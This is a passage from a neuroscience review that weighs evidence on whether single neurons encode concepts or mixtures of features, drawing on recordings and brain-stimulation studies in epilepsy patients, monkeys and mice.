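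Suthana, Ekstrom, Yassa and Stark published a separate reply in 2021. Suthana and Ekstrom had worked on an earlier experiment that reported different responses to pictures of the same person, depending on whether the picture was a target or a lure. Rey and colleagues object that the experiment did not vary the context and that nobody compared the two responses statistically.

A small example shows why concept cells with links between them can't be the whole answer. Suppose someone remembers four events.

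| Person | Place | Season |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Café | Winter |
| Ana | Airport | Summer |
| Ben | Café | Summer |
| Ben | Airport | Winter |

To recall when Ana was in the café, the brain has to get from "Ana" and "café" to "winter". Let a, b, c and d be how much more strongly the assemblies for Ana, Ben, the café and the airport excite "winter" than "summer". Recalling the two winter events (Ana in the café and Ben at the airport) requires a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d must be positive. Recalling the two summer events (Ana at the airport and Ben in the café) requires a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same sum must be negative. No set of connection strengths can satisfy both conditions. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so some neuron has to respond to a combination, such as Ana in the café.

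Such a neuron doesn't have to be in the hippocampus, and a few might be enough. But the example shows a gap in the evidence from Rey and colleagues. Their stories shared only a person (or, in some sessions, a place), and the other details, such as the time and event, were different in each. The Christmas picture alone identified the rest of its story, so the patients never needed a conjunctive neuron.

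### An experiment that could decide

The two sides make different predictions about four events arranged as in the table. If Quian Quiroga is right, neurons that respond to Ana should fire equally in both of her events, and the activity for each event should be roughly the sum of the responses to its person, place and season. If Kolibius and colleagues are right, some neurons that respond to none of these alone should fire for just one event, and fire again when the patient recalls it. Bausch and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate outcome, with many neurons responding to a single person, place or season and a few to combinations.

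To decide between these, experimenters would have to write the events, so that patients add as little of their own as possible. They would test each person, place and season alone before and after the events, and show each event only once before the first recall, as Rolls demands. Repeating the recall the next day would answer Rey and colleagues' objection about reliability. If neurons for single events matter to memory, they should not fire when the patient forgets the event. If patients recall all four events correctly but the hippocampus has neurons only for the individual people, places and seasons, the combinations must be stored elsewhere.

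The main obstacle is that each recording captures so few neurons. If each event recruits 1% of hippocampal neurons, a recording of 80 neurons would contain about three episode-specific ones across the four events. At 0.1%, nearly three in four recordings would contain none. Testing Rolls's version would also require placing wires in the dentate gyrus with certainty.

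## Are selective and mixed neurons found in different places?

Concept cells come from the medial temporal lobe, and the best-known mixed neurons come from the prefrontal cortex. This does not by itself show that the two regions use different codes. If they did, each side of the debate could be right about its own region, and an observer looking for neurons that each represent one concept would only need to record from the medial temporal lobe.

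But besides brain region, the experiments differ in species, training, task and how researchers chose neurons, and any of these could help produce the contrast. The patients were looking at things they had known for years, while Rigotti and colleagues studied trained monkeys that were remembering sequences of objects.

### Word meanings in the frontal lobe

Neurons tuned to meanings are found in the prefrontal cortex as well as the medial temporal lobe. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded from the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients who were awake during surgery to implant a deep brain stimulator. Each patient listened to about 130 sentences during the recording. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups by meaning, such as food, animals, actions and names. Of 287 neurons, 48 (17%) responded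 differently to at least one group than to the rest, and most of these preferred only one group.

These neurons are much less selective than concept cells. "Food" is a far broader category than "Halle Berry", and the neurons also fired to other words. On a scale from 0 (the same response to every group) to 1 (a response to only one group), the selective neurons recorded with metal electrodes averaged 0.32. A decoder that combined them identified a word's group 31% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The experiment did not include pictures, so it didn't test whether a neuron that preferred food words would also respond to a photograph of a cake.

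The neurons' preferences depended on the sentence. When patients heard the same words in scrambled order, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine selective neurons that the group could compare. The neurons' overall firing rate hardly changed, which counts against the explanation that patients paid less attention to the scrambled words. Neurons also distinguished words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", more than words with related meanings, such as "son" and "dad". An observer could label one of these cells "food", but the label would describe its responses better in a sentence than in a list. Each side of the dispute could cite such a cell as evidence, because it prefers one kind of meaning and its response also depends on the surrounding words.

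The left prefrontal cortex, too, encodes more than meaning. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* reports neurons there that encoded the sounds and syllables of words a person was about to say.

### Two regions in the same patients

A fair comparison of two brain regions requires recording from both while the same people do the same task. Minxha, Adolphs and colleagues did this with 13 patients in *Flexible recruitment of memory-based choice representations by the human medial frontal cortex* (2020). They recorded 663 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala and 767 in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Patients saw pictures of human faces, monkey faces, fruits and cars. In some blocks they reported whether a picture belonged to a given category, and in others whether they had seen it before. They answered by pressing a button or moving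 their eyes.

Before a picture appeared, 22% of the frontal neurons fired differently depending on the task, compared with 12% in the hippocampus and amygdala. A decoder identified the task 90% of the time from the frontal neurons and 70% of the time from the hippocampus and amygdala neurons. A decoder trained on button presses and tested on eye movements worked only for the frontal neurons.

The code for the pictures showed the opposite pattern. In the hippocampus and amygdala, a decoder for the picture's category generalized fully from one task to the other, and the code for familiarity was also stable. In the frontal cortex, both codes changed with the task. An observer could therefore use the same decoder in both tasks to read what the patient was looking at from the hippocampus and amygdala, but might have to retrain it for the frontal cortex.

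The proportions of specialised and mixed neurons clearly differ between brain regions, but the two kinds are not confined to separate regions. Some frontal neurons signalled the patient's choice only when it was based on memory, which can be described as either a narrow speciality or a nonlinear mixture of choice and task. *Criterion-selective neurons in the human medial frontal cortex track decision thresholds* (Layher, Skelin and colleagues, 2026) describes frontal neurons with another easily named speciality. They track how familiar something has to seem before a person will say they have seen it. In the hippocampus, many of the neurons that Chericoni and colleagues recorded followed several players in a chase at once.

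Comparisons within the cortex also give a mixed answer. In monkeys doing a memory task, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that nonlinear mixed selectivity was more prominent in prefrontal than parietal cortex (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*). But mice also have mixed neurons at the back of the cortex, according to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*. Anatomical regions may not be the right units to compare. In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) mapped more than 24,000 mouse neurons, about half of them prefrontal, and found that patterns of activity did not follow the anatomical borders within the prefrontal cortex.

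Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that researchers have few recordings of single neurons in the human anterior (front) temporal lobe. This region seems to be essential for general knowledge, and patients gradually lose their concepts when disease damages it. Nobody yet knows whether its code is closer to concept cells or to mixed selectivity.

### Are concept cells missing in monkeys?

Ziv Williams, a neurosurgeon at Harvard who also worked on the word-meaning experiment, told The Transmitter that concept cells have "proved elusive in the monkey brain". If they exist only in people, the contrast between concept cells and mixed neurons might mostly be a difference between species.

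Few monkey experiments could have found concept cells, because these cells tend to respond to familiar things, and many laboratory monkeys are shown fractals or simple shapes that mean nothing outside the experiment. In a fair test, experimenters would show a monkey many pictures of individuals it knows, taken from different angles, and record from its medial temporal lobe. In place of a written name, they could play each individual's call, which has no visual resemblance to its face.

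Tyree, Metke and Miller reported something close to this in 2023 in marmosets, small monkeys that live in family groups. They found hippocampal neurons that responded selectively to a certain individual's face or voice, and also found that single neurons and the wider population could link faces to voices for several individuals. "Missing" is therefore too strong, although a neuron that links faces to voices for several individuals is not a concept cell for one of them.

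Rey and colleagues found that neurons for particular people responded the same way across different stories. They think the human medial temporal lobe may store memories on a different principle from that of other animals. They suggest that language gives the human hippocampus inputs that reflect what a thing means more than how it looks. They acknowledge, though, that the hippocampus is very similar in humans, monkeys and rodents, and that measuring a difference would require running the same experiment in each species.

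The closest existing comparison is between the two hidden-rule tasks, which Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys and Courellis and colleagues gave to patients. The monkeys represented context in an abstract format in both the frontal lobe and the hippocampus, while in the patients the inferred rule reorganised only the hippocampus. Mormann told The Transmitter that such differences between species are "striking" and tend to be ignored. But the monkeys had practised their task before the recordings, while the patients learned theirs during the session, so training could explain the difference just as well as species.

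### Before and after training

To find out whether training creates mixed neurons, experimenters have to record before it begins. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020) did this in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, using six monkeys that had never taken part in an experiment. At first, the monkeys earned juice for looking at a spot in the middle of a screen and could ignore the shapes that appeared. A white square might appear in one place, then a second and a half later in the same place or the opposite one. Four of the monkeys then learned to report whether the second stimulus matched the first in location, shape or both.

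The group counted a neuron as nonlinear if its response to a location or shape depended on whether it matched the previous one. For locations, the proportion of nonlinear neurons during the second stimulus rose from 6.2% before training to 12.3% after it, and the population's dimensionality rose from 5.7 to 10.3. For shapes, neither the proportion of nonlinear neurons (5.8% before training and 6.7% after) nor the dimensionality changed much, but the proportion of purely selective neurons in the pause after the second shape rose from 9.0% to 22.6%. Training can therefore increase pure selectivity as well as mixed selectivity.

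Dang and colleagues conclude that mixing doesn't require training, because some neurons were already nonlinear before it. This conclusion is uncertain because their test used a 5% threshold, so about one neuron in 20 would pass by chance, and the proportions before training were barely above that. The rise for locations is too large for chance to explain.

The increase also seems to last when the monkey is not doing the task. After training, 9.3% of neurons were nonlinear while monkeys passively watched the squares and 11.7% while they did the task, but the difference was not significant. *Prefrontal cortical plasticity during learning of cognitive tasks* reports something similar in two monkeys with permanently implanted electrodes. More neurons became involved as the monkeys learned, and changes also appeared during a control task that stayed the same throughout.

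Two other results are evidence against the idea that mixing is essential for complex behaviour. Nonlinear neurons were no more common when the monkeys had to remember both location and shape than when they had to remember shape alone. Nonlinear selectivity also didn't decline when the monkeys made mistakes, although it had in the recordings that Rigotti and colleagues analysed. But the monkeys made few mistakes, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could easily have missed a decline.

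### Modules that change what they hold

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) favour the task as the explanation. Their preprint, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, reports the study of prefrontal clusters that *Nature Neuroscience* published in August 2026. Mice heard two tones, each high or low, with a one-second pause after each. They then had to lick a spout if the tones matched and hold still if they didn't. During the first pause they had to remember the tone, and during the second, whether to lick.

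The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 241 in the parietal cortex, which lies further back. A decoder trained to tell high from low tones during the first pause could also predict from the prefrontal neurons whether the mouse would lick after the second pause. The prefrontal neurons seemed to fall into four clusters. One cluster distinguished the tones while they played, and another encoded the tone during the first pause and the planned action during the second.

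The memory cluster is a module, but it specialises in an operation rather than in particular content. An observer who labelled it "low tone" would be right during the first pause but wrong during the second, when the same activity meant "lick". Osako and colleagues suspect that low tones and licking share a direction because early in training the mice earned water only when the second tone was low. The label "holding something in memory" would be correct in both pauses, but it wouldn't tell the observer what the mouse was remembering.

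The neurons in such a module are still mixed, since their firing depends on the tone at one time and the action at another. Modules and mixed neurons can therefore coexist, but researchers still dispute whether neurons form distinct groups. Posani and colleagues found few such groups across the mouse cortex. Osako and colleagues argue that the task in that study, turning a wheel towards a patch, directly links what the mouse sees to what it does, while in their own task the same tone can require different actions.

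That is plausible, but the evidence for separate groups is not yet conclusive. The main test showed that the neurons' response profiles did not form a single bell-shaped cloud. A continuous cloud with a few long arms would give the same result, and an algorithm could still divide it into clusters. In simulated networks, silencing a cluster disrupted the expected part of the task, but the researchers have not yet done this in mice, according to MIT's Picower Institute. Recording the same neurons during both the tone task and the wheel task would show whether the task makes the difference.

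Monkeys also reuse patterns of prefrontal activity across tasks. Neuroscience News' *Brain Rebuilds New Skills Using "Cognitive LEGO Blocks"* describes a study by Sina Tafazoli and Timothy Buschman in which the same patterns appeared in tasks that shared a component, such as telling colours apart. But a thoroughly mixed population of neurons can also reuse patterns, so this finding doesn't show that monkeys have separate groups of neurons.

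### Which neurons get recorded

Liam Paninski described a bias in which an experimenter with a single electrode finds the striking cells and misses their quieter neighbours. This bias can be large. Suppose a region has 10 specialists with strong responses and 90 mixed neurons with weak ones. If the experimenter notices nine of the specialists but only 18 of the mixed neurons, a third of the recorded cells will be specialists, although specialists make up only a tenth of the region.

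Some researchers deliberately select responsive neurons. To compare active and passive viewing, *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex* focused on neurons that had responded to at least one stimulus, because the others were unlikely to be informative. This makes sense for that comparison, but such a sample can't show how common specialized neurons are.

High-density probes reduce the problem by recording whichever neurons are nearby. Le Merre and colleagues recorded 617 neurons with one probe in one session. In their data, neurons tuned to the mouse's choice were especially common among those with high spontaneous firing rates. Fast-firing neurons are also the easiest to find with a single electrode, so single-electrode recordings would probably lead researchers to overestimate how many neurons are tuned to choice.

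Screening for responsive cells seems to matter more than the type of electrode. Jamali and colleagues recorded without screening, using metal electrodes in ten patients (about five neurons per session) and Neuropixels probes in three others (about 51 per session). They found that 14% of neurons were selective for meaning with the metal electrodes and 19% with the probes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

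Researchers who record every cell they can may still miss specialists if they then discard quiet cells, as Posani and colleagues did. Osako and colleagues left out only neurons that fired at most once every ten seconds, but even this looser cutoff would probably have excluded the Jennifer Aniston neuron. Concept-cell researchers partly avoid these biases, because the wires stay where the surgeon put them and spike sorting can pick out nearly silent cells. But they introduce another bias when they choose which pictures to show.

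The table compares the main data sets. Few of these experiments varied one factor and held the rest constant. Minxha and colleagues varied only the brain region, and Dang and colleagues came close to varying only training.

| Data set | Region | Species | Task | Neurons included | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | Medial temporal lobe | Human | Viewing pictures and names | All 993 units, with pictures chosen to suit the patient | 51 units responded invariantly |
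| Rey and colleagues | Hippocampus and amygdala | Human | Learning and retelling stories | 33 of 737 units that distinguished two people or places | Only one changed with the story |
| Minxha and colleagues | Hippocampus, amygdala and medial frontal cortex | Human | Categorising or recognising pictures | 1,430 neurons near fixed electrodes | Picture code steadier in the hippocampus and amygdala, task code steadier in frontal cortex |
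| Jamali and colleagues | Left prefrontal cortex | Human | Listening to sentences | 287 neurons, not screened for responses | 17% preferred a kind of meaning, more strongly in sentences |
| Rigotti and colleagues | Prefrontal cortex | Monkey | Remembering two objects in order | 237 neurons, pooled across sessions | Varied nonlinear mixing, with high dimensionality |
| Dang and colleagues | Prefrontal cortex | Monkey | Matching locations or shapes, before and after training | Every neuron the electrodes isolated | Training increased mixing for locations but not for shapes |
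| Posani and colleagues | 43 regions of cortex | Mouse | Turning a wheel towards a patch | Units firing at least once every two seconds | Few distinct types outside primary sensory cortex |
| Osako and colleagues | Prefrontal and parietal cortex | Mouse | Comparing two tones | Units firing more than once every ten seconds | Clusters that seem to share an operation |

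## What stimulation of face-selective cortex shows

Recording neurons shows only that their firing correlates with something, such as a face or a rule, not that the brain uses the firing. In the film example, neurons 2 and 3 carry the time of day as well as the place, and a decoder can recover both. If no later neuron subtracts one rate from the other, the brain doesn't use their information about day and night, and the person relies on other cells for it, but the decoder's score is the same as if the brain did use it.

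To settle this, researchers have to change the activity and see whether perception changes too. Surgeons already do this before removing brain tissue from epilepsy patients. They pass small currents through implanted electrodes to find out what the tissue does and whether the current brings on the sensations of a seizure. The patient is awake and can describe what happens. Some electrodes lie on the fusiform gyrus, which contains face-selective areas, so researchers can test whether those areas do what the recordings suggest.

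### What a causal test requires

If recordings show that a site responds more to faces than to anything else, stimulating it should change how faces look. Testing this prediction requires sham trials, in which the patient is asked the same questions but gets no current, because a patient who expects an effect may report one. Stimulating a nearby site that is not face-selective shows whether any current in that part of the brain would have the same effect. Having the patient look at an object shows whether the current disturbs vision in general. Because the experimenter decides when the current flows, chance lapses of attention are unlikely to produce the same report on several stimulation trials.

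The meaning of a positive result depends on how stimulation affects the patient. If a current makes a patient see a face on a blank surface, extra activity at that site is enough to cause the perception of a face, provided the rest of the brain is working. If the current leaves the patient unable to recognise anyone, recognition probably depends on the site's normal activity, which the current has disrupted.

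Different accounts of the code predict different changes in how faces look during stimulation. The invented cells 1 and 2 from the discussion of face coordinates fire at 20 + 3x + 4y and 20 + 4x − 3y spikes per second for a face of width x and eyebrow heaviness y. If a current adds 25 spikes per second to cell 1 alone, a later stage that calculates the face from the two rates will overestimate x by 3 and y by 4. Ana, at (2, 0), will look like someone at (5, 4), and Berta, at (−2, 3), like someone at (1, 7). Both faces will look broader and heavier in the brow, but no more like each other. If the current instead drives a cell that stores Ana's face, everyone should look more like Ana.

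If face-selective cortex helps to represent many kinds of things, electrically stimulating it should also change how some objects other than faces look. The concept-cell view predicts little either way, because it concerns the medial temporal lobe and not the visual cortex.

### Faces that change

Josef Parvizi's group at Stanford tested both sides of the brain in 2014. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, by Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, describes ten patients, five with electrodes on the right and five on the left. Each patient looked at the face of someone in the room while a physician passed a current, usually of 2 to 8 milliamperes, between two neighbouring electrodes for one to three seconds, or ran a sham trial with no current. The physician asked what the patient had noticed. Independent reviewers transcribed the videos and sorted the reports into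 changes in the face, other visual changes and no change.

All five patients with electrodes in the right hemisphere saw the face change. One said the doctor looked harsher and more masculine, and another said the middle of his eyes had twisted. A third said it was "almost like you were a cat", although the features had not moved. Sham trials produced no such distortions.

Parvizi's group had already reported one of the five, a 45-year-old man, in 2012. "You just turned into somebody else," he told the examiner. He described distortions when current passed through two face-selective electrodes (seven trials), but not during four sham trials or three trials with a nearby pair that was not face-selective. He explained afterwards that the face had drooped and stretched but had not become anyone in particular. That fits a feature code better than stored faces, although activating many stored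 faces at once might also produce a blur. The controls with objects were limited, since he looked only once at a television and once at a balloon during stimulation. He noticed only slight changes in them, which he couldn't describe well.

The patients' reports are uncertain evidence. Some patients hesitated a lot, and one asked whether the person in front of her had just smiled. The same physician tested every patient, and a follow-up question, such as whether only the face had changed, could steer someone who was unsure. Leading questions are a less plausible explanation for the report of a cat.

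More surprisingly, the five patients who saw faces change all had their electrodes on the right. The recordings had given little reason to expect a difference between the sides, with 13 face-selective electrodes on the right and 12 on the left. Of the five patients with electrodes on the left, four saw lights, sparkles or changes of colour, such as blue and white balls of light travelling upwards, and the fifth noticed nothing. If the side made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252.

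The face-selective cells on the left may still have a function. Rangarajan and colleagues point out that stimulation on the left had impaired face naming in earlier experiments, whereas their own patients only had to look. The difference between the two sides may also not be specific to faces. *Right hemispheric dominance of visual phenomena evoked by intracerebral stimulation*, also from 2014, covers 562 stimulations of the visual cortex in 22 patients and finds that stimulating the right side produces more visual effects in general.

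### Faces on a box and a ball

The Stanford patients mostly looked at faces, so their reports provide little evidence about whether face-selective cortex helps people see anything else. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested this in a patient with strips of electrodes along his fusiform gyri, stimulating single sites while he looked at various objects. Stimulating sites that recordings had shown to be strongly face-selective made him see an illusory face, whatever the object, while stimulating sites with a preference for colour made him see rainbows. He reported no change in the object itself. The two kinds of site serve as controls for each other, because a general disturbance of vision would not produce faces at one and rainbows at the other.

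The illusory faces were brief. Discover's *Facephenes* quotes the patient, a 26-year-old Japanese man. He saw two eyes and a mouth on a box, but only for the first second. The features he saw on a ball were sideways and reminded him of a cartoon character he couldn't identify. When he looked at one of the experimenters, the man's face turned into that of an anime character. During stimulation, one of the Stanford patients saw a face and a body in the curtains, and another saw a human face appear on a black spot on top of the television and then disappear.

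Schalk and colleagues conclude that some regions have only one function, and they warn against assuming that the brain uses whatever a decoder can recover from it. Researchers can often decode something about objects other than faces from face-selective cortex, yet the patient still saw the box as a box during stimulation there. This is a fairly strong argument against an extreme version of the distributed view, in which every part of the visual cortex contributes to every percept. It is weaker against a modest version, because the patient only described what he saw. Nobody asked him to tell two similar boxes apart during stimulation, so a small loss of that ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

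### Losing track of who it is

Stimulation can distort a face without making it unrecognisable. The man who saw the examiner's face droop named photographs of famous people about as well during stimulation, when he made one error in five, as during sham trials, when he made two in five. Jacques Jonas, Bruno Rossion and their colleagues in Nancy have found a few sites where stimulation does stop patients from recognising faces. They use thin electrodes that surgeons insert into the brain, rather than strips on its surface.

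One such site was in the right inferior occipital gyrus, behind the fusiform gyrus. *Focal electrical intracerebral stimulation of a face-sensitive area causes transient prosopagnosia* describes a patient who suddenly could not recognise faces while the current was on. Prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise people by their faces, usually follows brain damage. The group's review, *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, reports that the same patient also had trouble telling unfamiliar faces apart.

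Two more patients lost the ability to identify faces during stimulation of the right anterior fusiform gyrus. The first was tested only on naming, so they might have recognised the faces but been unable to find the names. *Intracerebral electrical stimulation of the right anterior fusiform gyrus* reports the second case, which better distinguishes recognition from naming because some of the tests didn't require a name. The patient, who was normally excellent at recognising faces, had to point to the celebrity among several faces and match pictures of strangers during stimulation. This patient's impairment was specific to faces.

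The case closest to the stored-face prediction is that of a young woman known as MB. *A face identity hallucination (palinopsia) generated by intracerebral stimulation* reports that a current in the lateral part of her right fusiform gyrus made her see part of another person's face built into the face in front of her. When she looked at an object or a scene, she saw an individual face superimposed on it. But she couldn't identify whose features they were, so the current hadn't brought a known person to mind, as activating a grandmother cell should. Palinopsia also means seeing something again after it has gone, so the features might have come from a face she had seen recently rather than from a permanent store.

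The evidence comes from only a handful of patients. *Intracerebral electrical stimulation to understand the neural basis of human face identity* calls losses of recognition extremely rare, whereas several groups have reported distortions. In the Nancy cases, all on the right side, the effective sites were also strongly face-selective. But case reports are written because stimulation had an effect. Measuring how well selectivity predicts an effect also requires data from sites where stimulation did nothing.

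### Face-selective sites where nothing happened

Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) report those numbers in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*. They recorded from 357 electrodes in the temporal cortex of eight patients and stimulated fusiform sites in seven of them. Patients looked at a person by the bed and reported whether the face changed. The researchers counted a site as effective only if the change was specific to faces, recurred over several trials and appeared regardless of which other electrode completed the circuit. The table shows how many sites met this standard.

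| Part of the fusiform gyrus | Face-selective sites | Other sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 6 of 17 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 31 |
| Middle | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 21 |
| Both | 6 of 24 | 3 of 28 | 9 of 52 |

No patient reported a distortion during a sham trial, so expectation is a poor explanation for the nine effective sites. But stimulation had no effect at three-quarters of the face-selective sites, and it did have an effect at three sites that were not face-selective.

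If the nine effective sites had fallen at random among the 52, six or more would have been face-selective about 16% of the time, and all nine would have been posterior only about 0.5% of the time. These figures treat the sites as independent, which isn't quite right because several came from the same patient. Still, a site's location predicted the effect better than its selectivity did. Similarly, Rangarajan and colleagues had found that although their effective sites were more face-selective on average, selectivity could not predict the result at a single site.

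The three exceptions are easy to explain, because each lay next to a face-selective site, within reach of the current, and two were weakly selective themselves. The 18 face-selective sites without an effect are harder to explain. In one patient studied by Schrouff and colleagues, stimulating a posterior face-selective site made one side of a face change, turned features into a cartoon and, with the patient's eyes closed, produced the impression of a face. Stimulating two other face-selective sites only a centimetre further forward had no effect.

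Those sites may carry information about faces that the patient's experience doesn't depend on, or other areas may make up for a brief disturbance. Or the experimenters may have used the wrong test. A patient who looks at a familiar doctor and reports whether the face is distorted is judging its appearance, but the Nancy group found an effect at anterior sites when patients had to recognise someone. Researchers who used only the Stanford test at those anterior sites might well have concluded that the sites did nothing.

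Schrouff and colleagues call the reports anecdotal and say that they stimulated too few sites further forward to draw definite conclusions. Their results are still sobering for anyone who hopes to read the brain from recordings. Face selectivity was easy to measure at all 24 sites, but it did not predict which six would change what the patient saw when stimulated.

### Monkeys that judge faces

Monkeys can't describe how a face changes during stimulation, but they can make the same judgement thousands of times, and experimenters can choose where to put the electrode and use much smaller currents. In 2006 Arash Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky trained two monkeys to judge whether noisy pictures showed a face or something else. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferotemporal cortex made the monkeys choose "face" more often, but stimulating other sites did not. The bias was larger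 at more selective sites, so selectivity did predict the result here.

A monkey that chooses "face" more often may have seen something face-like, or may just have become readier to give that answer. Stimulating other sites had no effect, so the monkey wasn't simply answering "face" whenever a current came on. But the current may still have changed the decision without changing how the picture looked. Rangarajan and colleagues add that the effect, unlike in people, did not depend on which side of the brain was stimulated, although one monkey per side is too few to test this properly.

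In 2017 Sebastian Moeller, Doris Tsao and colleagues gave monkeys the harder task of judging whether two pictures showed the same individual. According to Schrouff and colleagues, stimulating the anterior medial patch, where Chang and Tsao had found cells that follow axes, made two pictures of one individual look like different individuals. Either code can explain this result. If the current shifts Ana's face from (2, 0) to (5, 4) in a feature code, but only for one picture, the two no longer match. They would also stop matching if the current pulled one of the pictures towards a stored face.

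Moeller's group also tested objects. The current had no effect on many of them but altered some, including apples and cartoon houses. Some of the affected objects did not activate the patch at all, according to Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions*. The monkeys' task was more sensitive than the patient reports used by Schalk and colleagues, which may explain why the two sets of findings seem to conflict. The monkeys' task detects any difference between two pictures, while a patient has to notice a change and describe it.

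The result for apples fits the idea that a face cell is a cell whose axis points towards faces, because an apple is round and so lies some way in that direction. The effect on objects that the patch did not respond to needs another explanation. Stimulation adds extra firing, which may affect later stages even if the patch normally contributes nothing to seeing those objects. The current may also have spread from a forward patch to the one furthest back. The group found that the patch furthest back responded to the objects whose appearance the current could alter, while patches further forward were more specialised. In either case, the result would not show that the unresponsive patch normally helps a monkey see those objects.

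Afraz's group later stimulated the cortex with light instead of electric current. The researchers made some neurons sensitive to light, which let them avoid activating passing fibres from distant cells. The monkey looked at a picture and reported whether stimulation had just occurred. To find out what the monkey saw, the researchers had a computer distort the picture in many ways and search for distortions that the monkey mistook for stimulation. These distorted pictures are the closest anyone has come to a monkey's description of how stimulation changes what it sees.

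The effects of stimulation depended on the site, the strength of the light and the picture in view. So an observer could not list one fixed percept for each group of neurons. This is partly expected under the simplest feature code, since the same step from Ana's face and from Berta's leads to different faces. But the size of the effect also varied with the picture, and in that code the step has the same length everywhere. Either later stages combine the extra firing with the picture nonlinearly, or equal steps are easier to notice in some pictures than in others.

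### Where the current goes

Spread also matters in patients, and one patient in Nancy had enough electrodes to measure it. Angelini, Jacques and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, showed him six pictures per second. Every fifth picture was a face and the rest were objects. Neural activity that rises and falls six times per second is a response to pictures in general, but faces appeared 1.2 times per second, and activity at that rate can come only from neurons that respond differently to faces. The stimulating current pulsed 55 times per second, so the researchers could filter out its interference and keep measuring while it was on.

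Of 142 recording contacts on the two sides of his ventral visual cortex, 61 were face-selective. The group applied 1 milliampere for ten seconds at each of four face-selective sites, three times per site. Each time, face-selective activity fell at some distant contacts as well as near the electrode. It fell significantly at 4 to 12 contacts, depending on the site. Some were further forward, some further back and some in the opposite hemisphere. The general response to pictures hardly changed.

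A contact's distance from the stimulated site did not predict how much stimulation affected it, but its face selectivity did for three of the four sites. The effect therefore seems to spread along the connections between face-selective areas, not simply outwards through the tissue. The activity that makes a patient see a nose droop may be several centimetres from the electrode.

The direction of the change also complicates interpretation. In the example with cells 1 and 2, the current added spikes, as one would naturally assume it does when a face appears on a box. But in this patient it reduced face-selective activity. Experimenters who stimulate at the bedside generally don't know whether they have increased or decreased activity, and a single current may do both in different places.

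The patient had to raise his hand if anything changed, and he never did. Angelini and colleagues suggest this was because his face recognition was below normal and the faces appeared only briefly among many objects. Both explanations are plausible, and he is only one patient. But his case shows that a current can disturb face-selective activity in much of the network without the person reporting any change. The same may have happened at some of the 18 quiet sites in the Stanford data.

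### Why a patch is not a cell

According to the Nancy group's review, each recording contact of the kind they used picks up the pooled activity of at least hundreds of thousands of neurons. A current through such a contact must act on a similar number of neurons, even before it spreads. The film example shows how much this limits what stimulation can reveal about a code.

Suppose the person is looking at a garden at night, when neurons 2 and 3 fire at 0 and 8 spikes per second. In the equivalent pure code, one neuron fires at about 11 for kitchens and another at about 11 by day, so both are silent. The table shows what a later stage would decode if someone stimulated these neurons.

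| Code | Neurons driven | Garden at night becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Neuron 2 by 16 | Kitchen by day |
| Mixed | Neurons 2 and 3 by 8 each | Kitchen at night |
| Pure | Kitchen neuron by 11 | Kitchen at night |
| Pure | Both neurons by 11 each | Kitchen by day |

Stimulating one neuron at a time distinguishes the two codes, which a linear decoder applied to recordings can't do. Stimulating one neuron in the mixed code changes both the place and the time of day, while stimulating the kitchen neuron in the pure code changes only the place. But stimulating both mixed neurons equally has exactly the same effect as stimulating the kitchen neuron. An effect that one word describes can therefore come from a group of cells, none of which can be described by one word.

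When stimulation makes a patient see a face and nothing else, it shows that the patch's combined activity pushes perception towards a face. Each cell may still respond to its own mixture of features, as Chang and Tsao's cells do. If one cell fires more as faces get wider and another fires less, raising both by the same amount gives later stages of processing no information about width. What the patient sees would then depend on which cells the current happened to drive most strongly, which may be why the reported changes are so varied and hard to describe.

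Stimulation studies therefore provide much better evidence about what regions do than about how the brain encodes objects. Parts of the right fusiform gyrus contribute more to seeing faces than their neighbours do, which is hard to reconcile with a code that spreads every object evenly over the visual cortex. It is less clear whether these parts also help people see other things, because the results from the man with the box and the monkeys with the apples suggest different answers.

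The evidence leans towards these cells encoding facial features rather than stored individuals, because stimulation usually warped the face a subject saw and did not turn it into one particular person. This is not conclusive, because even if the cells did encode individuals, a current that activated the cells for thousands of faces at once would be unlikely to produce one clear face. A proper test would stimulate a few cells at one site while the subject looked at many different faces, and measure whether every face changed in the same way and by the same amount or became more like one particular face.

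### Patients who steered their own neurons

Nobody has run the equivalent test on a concept cell, which would mean stimulating the Halle Berry neuron and asking the patient who comes to mind. A current strong enough to activate that neuron would also activate the cells around it. Neighbouring neurons in a face patch share a preference for faces, but those in the hippocampus do not seem to prefer related things, so the patient would probably experience a jumble of unrelated things. Stimulating only that neuron might have no noticeable effect, even if concept cells do everything their proponents say. Waydo and colleagues estimated that a typical picture activates millions of neurons, and if so, a patient should not notice one more or less.

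The closest experiment is by Moran Cerf and colleagues from 2010, in which patients brought out one of two superimposed pictures by thinking about it. It was causal in a sense, because the experimenters told patients which picture to bring out and then recorded their neurons. Patients often succeeded on their first attempt. They raised the firing of some neurons while lowering that of others, and could do so even when this went against what was on the screen. This means that what a person is trying to think about can drive these cells, which recordings of people passively looking at pictures cannot show.

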